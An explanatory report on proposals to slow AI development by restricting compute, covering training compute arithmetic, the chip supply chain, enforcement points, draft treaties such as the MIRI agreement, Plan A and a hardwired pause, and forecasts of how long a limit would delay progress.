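# Slowing AI by restricting compute: economic costs and political consequences

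## What does it mean to slow AI by restricting compute?

Restricting compute is a proposed way to slow AI development. Compute means both the computing work used to train or run an AI system and the chips that do that work. The most capable AI models of the day, usually called frontier models, need very large numbers of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. A government that wanted slower progress could therefore limit how many chips companies make, who may buy them, or what their owners may do with them. These limits differ from safety regulation, which governs how companies test, secure, release or use their models but does not cap the total amount of computing.

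Much of the vocabulary comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It lists the reasons people give for wanting a slowdown: developers may be unable to protect their models from theft, safety research may lag behind capabilities, or society may need more time to prepare. It does not recommend a slowdown, and it describes the opportunity cost (the benefits society would give up) as extremely high.

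### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, chips process an enormous amount of data, much of it text from the internet, and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training.

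Researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes the chips make over that data. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than an amount of computation.

The case for limiting compute rests on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed in experiments. When developers train a model of a given design with more compute, data and parameters together, its prediction error falls roughly as a power law: error ≈ a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage, so steady progress requires compute to multiply year after year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends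 in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. Companies achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls massive amounts of compute "the cost of entry" to the frontier.

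Compute and capability are less closely linked than the smooth curve suggests. Scaling laws predict a model's error on its training objective, but Sastry and colleagues warn that they are a poor guide to when it will master a particular task. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (Transformer) reported that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some observers blamed weaker algorithms. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent gains come in good part from refining models after initial training and letting them compute for longer before they answer, though more compute in initial training still helps. These newer techniques also need chips, but because of them, a limit on the initial training run alone would leave open a larger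 share of the routes to progress than it would have in 2020.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute: outsiders can detect it, its owners can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and a few firms control its supply.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their physical scale. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and today's largest sites approach a gigawatt. Sites this large need substations and building permits, and they are visible in satellite images. But the images do not show what the computers are doing. Most data centres also handle ordinary work, so identifying AI training requires reports from the operator or some form of monitoring. A determined state might also hide a site underground, or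 developers might learn to split one training run across many small sites.

Compute can be withheld because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Published algorithms and data are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Some chips still get past restrictions, though. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page describes as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that "excludable", the term for goods that can be withheld, here means difficult to obtain rather than impossible.

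The most straightforward of the four properties is that compute can be counted. Chips have published speeds, memory sizes and connection rates, so a regulator who knows how many chips a site holds can work out the most computation it could do in a month. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues rate data, algorithms, talent and compute on all four properties, and compute is the only input that scores "high" on any of them. The ratings are their own judgements, but even critics have tended to accept this part of the argument.

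### From lithography machine to data centre

The concentration of chip supply determines where a limit on compute could take effect. The supply chain begins with ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that makes machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Developing them took decades and cost billions of dollars. The machines go to chip factories, most importantly those of TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chip, and Samsung had the rest.

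Most firms that design AI chips own no factories and have TSMC make their chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. That figure is now a dated guide to the whole AI chip market, because large customers have begun to design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses, with the combined computing power of two million H100s.

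To make an AI chip, a manufacturer must join a processor to stacks of very fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three makers of that memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and finds that TSMC controls essentially all the packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. A quota on packaging or memory would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a quota on advanced processors would also affect makers of phones and many other products.

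Finished chips end up in data centres. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that own chips and those that build frontier models only partly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use, so a regulator could reach them through the companies that rent it to them.

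### Five points at which a limit can act

The earliest point in the supply chain at which compute could be restricted is chip production. A government, or more plausibly a group of governments, would cap the amount of AI computing power that factories may produce each year. The cap would affect every user, though chips already in service would keep running. Sastry and colleagues expect such a quota to discourage investment in new factories and to raise prices, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. Since a factory takes years to build, lifting the quota might bring no extra chips for some time.

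Limits on chip sales control who receives chips, without limiting how many are made. Export controls are one example. Another is a "compute reserve", in which a public body would buy most of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at the pace it thinks safe. Unlike a quota, sales limits let the authorities choose between buyers, which makes them more precise but also more open to favouritism.

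A government can instead refuse permission to build data centres. Large sites are hard to conceal and already need planning and power approvals, so governments have an existing process for blocking them. But a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so capacity will keep rising for about that long unless the ban also stops projects under way.

A limit on the size of training runs caps the compute anyone may put into one model, without reducing the stock of chips. To enforce it, cloud companies could meter their customers, or manufacturers could build chips that exchange data at full speed only within a pre-approved group, which would make very large runs impractical. The restriction is much narrower than it sounds because it would not affect inference or experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training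 runs.

Finally, a government could restrict how each chip is used. A chip might carry a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time, and stop or slow down if the licence lapses. In principle, this would let a government allow inference but forbid large-scale training on the same hardware. However, Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms "highly speculative" in 2024 and worried that criminals could use a remote off-switch against the chips' owners.

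The choice between these points largely determines who bears the burden. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A limit on all production or all sales would therefore also affect businesses, scientists and smaller developers who train nothing near the frontier. A limit on the size of training runs would spare nearly all of them, but would require much closer supervision of the few companies it did affect.

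Any of these limits needs a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Most existing rules impose only duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and at 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. A company that planned a larger run had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests, but could then go ahead. A compute cap forbids the run. No model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the order appeared, but Grok 4 later used about five times that much. The order would have required its developer to report to the government, while a cap at the same level would have made the model illegal.

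### A worked example

The arithmetic that a regulator would use is simple. An H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Real training runs fall well short of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% utilisation:

- One chip does 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.
- A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days.
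- On 10,000 chips, that is 29 days.

The answer depends on the utilisation figure. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% in a similar calculation, which would lengthen the run to 39 days. Even at peak speed (100% utilisation), the run would take nearly 12 days on 10,000 chips, so an inspector who found that the cluster had run for only a week could rule out such a run.

A run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer close to the frontier. The largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much. The table applies the same assumptions to larger runs and larger clusters. Its last column is for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the biggest data centre Epoch AI knows of, on the generous assumption that one run could use all of its computing power, which equals that of 1.5 million H100s.

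| Training run | Chip-days | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 290 days | 29 days | 2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 14.5 million | 4 years | 145 days | 10 days |

A developer with few chips cannot make up for the shortage by training a model for four years, because better chips and methods would overtake the run before it finished. Epoch AI models a maximum sensible length for training runs for this reason. At the other end of the table, a site like Colossus 2 could pass 10^26 FLOP over a weekend. A regulator would need to know what the chips at such a site were doing almost day by day, and a register of their owners would not be enough.

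The Grok 4 figure may be out of date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already listed it as the largest known run in September 2025. At the usual fivefold annual growth, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP twelve months later. Either the trend has slowed or, perhaps more likely, companies have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI has had to estimate several models' training compute from their test scores. Compute is easy to count with access to the data centre, but a regulator would need a law to get that access.

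### The dispute over concentration

The features that make a compute limit enforceable also concentrate its cost and the power to enforce it. Supporters see this as an advantage, because if a few dozen companies and sites account for the frontier, the state can supervise them and leave everyone else's computers alone. Sastry and colleagues propose to exempt consumer hardware altogether, but they concede that societies rarely give policymakers the power to set the pace of an entire technical field, and that officials or well-connected firms could abuse it. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, from the newsletter From the New World, takes the objection much further. It accepts that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict and that a neutral compute cap is the best compromise in theory. But it predicts that any state that compiles a register of chips will go on to control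 their use, and it sees no real difference between a compute reserve and nationalisation. The two sides largely agree that hardware is practical to restrict, but disagree about whether a government with this power would keep to its original, narrow purpose.

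## Which strict limits have researchers proposed?

Most of the early calls for a binding limit on AI training date from 2023. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not define this limit in FLOP. Also in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an international treaty built around a global compute cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such drafts, describes a compute threshold as a first filter for models that may pose a high risk. It adds that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than legislation does.

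*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four would forbid training runs above a specific limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the limit open. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about half the highest proposed limit and 500 times the lowest.

A fixed limit also weakens over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. The most detailed proposals differ sharply in their response. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban much of the research that drives algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish that research and push them to rely on other sources of progress. A group of academics that includes William Fithian and Wesley Holliday would stop production of chips that can train frontier models,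 and accepts that better methods may limit how long the pause can last.

### A treaty that stops training at 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest of the four limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They wrote a draft treaty with articles, definitions and a preamble modelled on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would leave existing models in use but stop the development of more capable ones until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

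The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval. Inspectors monitor the run, which may use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Anyone who trains an existing model further may use at most 10^23 FLOP for the run.

A cap on initial training runs alone would leave developers free to keep training existing models, so the treaty would limit further training separately. This limit would cover every model that predates the treaty. xAI, for example, could keep selling access to Grok 4, but could use no more than one five-thousandth of the model's original training compute for another round of training.

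This limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would be illegal to repeat either run. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They describe their figures as best guesses that need further study.

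To make the ceiling enforceable, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count together if they were in the same place, worked on the same job or exchanged data at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. These criteria are meant to ensure that private individuals would almost never break the rule by accident.

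At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so they would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of legal size is therefore close to useless for breaking the main ban. But it could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would have to rely more on informants and developers' honesty than on the chip limit.

The treaty also requires a census of the chips that companies and governments already own. Officials would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on power consumption, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, rates this as much harder than tracking new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues think governments have to do it anyway. New chips may soon far outnumber old ones,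 but the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, and a small share of a very large stock could still be dangerous. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later let inspectors distinguish inference from training with fewer visits.

The most controversial part of the treaty is its restriction on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match the capability of a run of Grok 4's size in under six years, and consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. Progress can also come in jumps. Another estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed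 sevenfold. A different approach to AI might need few chips.

The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring system, with exemptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. The researchers proposing it say they dislike this ban and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers among them and gather intelligence on the rest. Their view that the ban is workable is a judgement rather than a finding, and it assumes that important ideas will keep coming from people governments already know about.

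The United States and China would lead the coalition through a joint Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow. Members would keep access to AI hardware under supervision, while countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, if those failed, take more forceful action to disrupt the project.

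The draft sets no end date for the restrictions. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of successes in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus on its methods, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. The draft says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders who prepare for a long halt can always shorten it.

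They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the benefits of better AI and America's technological lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and harm industry and financial markets. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they believe the present course creates more. They do not quantify these drawbacks. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting them, so a reader who thinks the chance is much lower has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

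Scher and colleagues decided to keep existing AI chips so that people could go on using current AI. This makes their treaty cheaper than one that would scrap the chips and close the factories. But a country that openly abandoned their treaty could resume large training runs quickly, and other members would have little time to respond. Under the stricter treaty, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild.

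### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about the dangers of superintelligence, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The new scenario runs year by year to 2040 and follows Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and describes it in the subtitle as the least bad plan it knows of.

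Plan A caps how capable AI models can be and raises the cap in stages. It does not hold down total compute, so data centres keep growing and models keep improving up to the cap. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, gives the timetable. Companies scale up quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at models as able as a human genius, so that researchers can work on alignment. The companies then deploy millions of copies of these models, and superintelligence follows around 2040.

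The deal depends on each side knowing where the other's chips are. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes "white sites", data centres that the rival government can audit. Its auditors check that monitoring technology is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Others work in chip factories to make sure new chips go to white sites. The aim is for each government to be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are under audit. According to *5 Plan A scenarios*, a response on the forum LessWrong, the plan would also concentrate compute in particular countries outside the deal, watched by the military.

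The remaining 1.5% is small but not trivial. If the same share of the world's AI compute went missing, it would equal between a tenth and a seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share. That is far too little to win an open race at the frontier, but it might be enough to run a capable stolen model or to test new training methods in secret.

Laptops and phones fall outside the main system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that a single H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device cannot contain one. Joining many weaker chips works badly because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest successful decentralised training run so far was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

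Plan A also prohibits rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Although the plan aims to slow AI, it tries to make companies get most of their gains from larger training runs rather than new algorithms, because auditors checking compliance can track compute far more easily than ideas.

The plan would require frontier training centres to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects publication to speed up safety research, expose hidden biases and make agreements easier to enforce. It would also help companies in several countries reach similar levels, which he wants so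 that no single company or government gets far ahead.

Readers argued over this choice in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One critic thought that limits on giant data centres would fail if researchers could still publish freely, because someone would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposed restricting advanced knowledge to people with security clearances, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. A reply that appears to come from one of the plan's authors warned that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant argued that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the deal might not survive.

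The disagreement is over whether people with few chips could develop such an algorithm. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, controlling the big data centres would limit most of it. The estimate was a remark in a discussion, and the critic did not find it reassuring.

Plan A also bans open-weight models, because auditors cannot supervise a model that anyone can download and modify. But in a debate under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan wrote that it would still work if it allowed open-weight models and far more inference without records of users' requests.

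That essay mainly criticizes the deal for having no real procedure for making decisions. In the scenario, governments ban a training practice once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. According to the essay, this only gives the stronger parties better information before they bargain and threaten. The objection is especially serious for Plan A, because a ceiling that rises in stages needs someone with the authority to decide when the next stage is safe, in addition to the inspectors that a fixed limit in FLOP would require.

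Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the US and Chinese governments would both sign. The plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks Washington is likely to reject those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment. Better monitoring would not settle the dispute, which is about relative power rather than cheating.

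The authors do not expect the arrangement to last indefinitely. According to the plan's summary, they assume that it will be about ten years before someone can assemble large amounts of untrackable compute, and that the necessary verification technology will take one or two years to develop. They expect the economy to grow extraordinarily fast even with the slowdown, roughly doubling every year according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to the Kokotajlo interview.

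*AI 2040* also sketches several alternatives, which the Japanese website Timewell lists as sabotaging China's AI effort (Plan B), using some of America's lead to improve safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). The same apparent author conceded in the discussion of the announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. A commenter there preferred a variant he called "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms advance. That variant is much closer to an ordinary compute limit than Plan A is.

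### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". Fithian, a statistician, and Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Chip factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody would train new frontier models for about ten years.

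An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs but inference does not. To answer a question, a chip passes data forward through the model once for each piece of the answer. Training also requires chips to work backwards through the model, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and update its value. Designers could go further and build the parameters of one approved model permanently into the circuits, so that the chip could run no other model.

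Chips built for a single model already exist. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen explain in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint, that such chips have had limited commercial appeal because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback. Holliday adds that inference-only chips could block any model that had not passed safety standards, and that AI systems could not use them to train their own successors.

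It is less certain whether engineers can make the restriction hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. Developers could probably convert some current inference chips to training without much effort, and a blog post has described how to do it with Amazon's Inferentia. New chips would have to be deliberately bad at training and stay that way while well-funded developers looked for ways around the restriction.

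In the meantime, governments would have to control the training-capable chips already in use. They would register the vast majority of these chips, verify that they are not training frontier models and phase them out as replacements arrive. Fithian expects registration to go fairly well because companies leave long paper trails when they buy equipment this expensive, not least to claim tax deductions. The difficulty that *The Closing Window* identifies also applies here, but it should shrink as the old chips go out of service. Under the MIRI treaty, it would last as long as the treaty did because training-capable chips would remain in use.

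Fithian also argues that verification does not need to be perfect. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, so a cheater would have to divert that many chips while pretending to use them for something else. If the chips had been H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would have used between 4 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer chips would have done more in the same time. A lone researcher with one computer would escape detection, but could not come near this scale with current methods.

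The working paper assumes both the United States and China want a pause, provided that each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a time, though not for the full ten years, and that this might interest China in joining. If a large country refused, the others could slow it by withholding parts of the chip supply chain. Fithian concedes that a pause would be much harder to impose on a superpower than to agree on.

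Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain why the agreement might last by treating it as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times. A country that cheats gains immediately but loses the later benefits of cooperation, so cheating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the loss. Monitoring helps because it shortens the time a cheater can benefit. The argument is weaker if one successful breach could bring a decisive and permanent advantage, because the other side might be unable to retaliate later. Many supporters of a pause believe that superintelligence would bring such an advantage.

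The three authors say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. To reduce the loss to science, they propose internationally governed "preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. They say the pause is meant to slow AI, and acknowledge that it could turn the current frontier developers into privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. They do not quantify the cost but expect society to keep the economic benefits of inference.

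### Other caps and cuts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a permanent system of limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he revised in 2025. Countries that host advanced chipmaking would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the training and running of AI. Hardware would report to its custodian, and directly to the agency, how much computation it had performed. Member countries would get technical support, and export controls would keep high-end hardware from non-members.

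Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady. This approach avoids a ban on research, but each cut would bring smaller developers under the rules.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares his numbers with those of the other three proposals that give them. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues published one of these in 2025 and called it a compute "pause button". Their chips would have tamper-proof limits on computation and run under licences that could be checked offline, while regulators traced chips and components through the supply chain. The table converts the speed limits into H100s running at peak speed.

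| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval or monitoring above | Limit on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No ban; monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |

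Miotti and Aguirre propose similar limits on total training compute, but Miotti's limit on speed is much stricter. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days on the largest cluster Aguirre would allow and nearly eight years on the largest Miotti would allow. In practice, Miotti's speed limit would stop a developer long before the limit on total training compute did.

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested cutting the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one to two years. This would probably interrupt many services that people already use, because the cut would apply to all available compute rather than to training alone. The MIRI treaty could last for decades without interrupting those services.

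### From drafts to evidence

No government has put any of these designs into practice, and each has a different kind of support. The MIRI treaty is a legal draft with precedents for many of its articles. The draft notes that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work against superintelligence. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario and built an economic model, but the model's results depend on the deal holding. Supporters of the hardwired pause can point to a concentrated supply chain and to existing chips that run only one model. But nobody has yet replaced a national fleet of AI chips with inference-only ones, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for verifying the old chips are still in development.

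| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on capability that rises in stages | No new chips that can train frontier models |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 | About ten years, perhaps longer |
| Parties | US and China first, then nearly all countries | US and China at the centre | US and China, ideally with others |
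| Enforcement | Chip census, inspections, sanctions, disruption of illegal projects | Mutual audits of data centres and chip factories | Control of chip production, register and phase-out of old chips |
| Algorithmic progress | Ban on much of the research | Publication, and a shift towards gains from compute | Affects how long the pause can last |
| Exit | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse | Superintelligence around 2040, after a stop for alignment research | End of the agreed period |
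| Costs its authors accept | Lost benefits of better AI, loss of the US lead, harm to industry and markets | Slower AI progress, though with very fast growth | Slower AI progress, possible monopolies |
| Modelled or tested | Described only | Economic model and scenario; no trial | Some component chips exist; no trial of the whole |

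## How much would a limit slow AI, and how long would it last?

The cost of a compute limit depends on how long it delays AI progress. Postponing a new generation of AI by ten years gives up far more than postponing it by six months. The delay is hard to estimate because AI progress depends on compute both for larger training runs and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit certainly restrains training runs, but how much it restrains algorithmic progress is much less certain, and this uncertainty causes most of the disagreement over the delay.

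### Larger runs and better algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes both effects. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and developers' research compute also grew exponentially.

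In the model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, although new ideas may become harder to find. Once these effects have settled, the growth rates follow a simple rule:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and r measures how strongly algorithms improve with experimental compute. Whitfill and his co-authors put γ at about 0.45 and r at about 0.95, the latter from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Experiments therefore matter almost as much as larger training runs. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the time horizon's growth rate.

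They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

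This forecast is for a commercial slowdown, and a strict legal cap could start sooner and cut growth further. The forecast also depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single value of γ fitted both families well, but the researchers do not consider two families decisive. The fit also weakened slightly among the largest models. Allowing for that increased the projected delay to week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

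The model's most contestable assumption is that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, holds back algorithmic progress. This rules out AI systems becoming so good at research that algorithms improve quickly without more chips. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the relationship is linear, stopping compute growth altogether would then cut horizon growth by about 90%. The projected dates already look late, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

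Any delay from a limit also has to be measured against what would have happened without one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in compute will slow even without a limit, because larger data centres take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If Epoch AI is right, some of the slowdown that follows a cap would have happened without it.

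### The same freeze, two years apart

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool from the group that wrote *AI 2040*, predicts a larger slowdown. With its default settings, which are Daniel Kokotajlo's, it predicts an "Automated Coder", an AI system that can take over the engineering work of AI research, in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the predicted date moves to 2039, and the time from automated coding to superintelligence increases from 16 months to well over five years.

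This estimate comes from a forum comment by someone who appears to work on the model, and it used an unreleased version. It is also very sensitive to the starting date. If growth stops two years later, at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031, a delay of about one year instead of nine. Existing chips keep running during the freeze, and in the model they provide almost enough compute by 2029 to automate coding.

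The later date is probably more realistic. A freeze in January 2027 would have to begin within months, and if a ban on new data centres exempted projects already under way, growth would take about two years to stop.

The commenter also explained the result without the full model. Surveys and interviews suggest that ten times as much experiment compute raises research output about 2.5-fold, which implies that roughly 70% of the growth in research output comes from compute and the rest from people. A freeze would eventually cut algorithmic progress to about 30% of its normal pace, but the effect builds up gradually, so the average over the first twelve years might be about half the normal pace. Algorithmic progress supplies roughly half of all progress. The rest comes from growth in training runs, which would stop at once, so overall progress during those years would run at about a quarter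 of its usual speed.

In the long run, the same figures imply that AI would progress at about 15% of its usual speed, close to the 10% implied by Whitfill's model. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations assume that research output depends mainly on compute.

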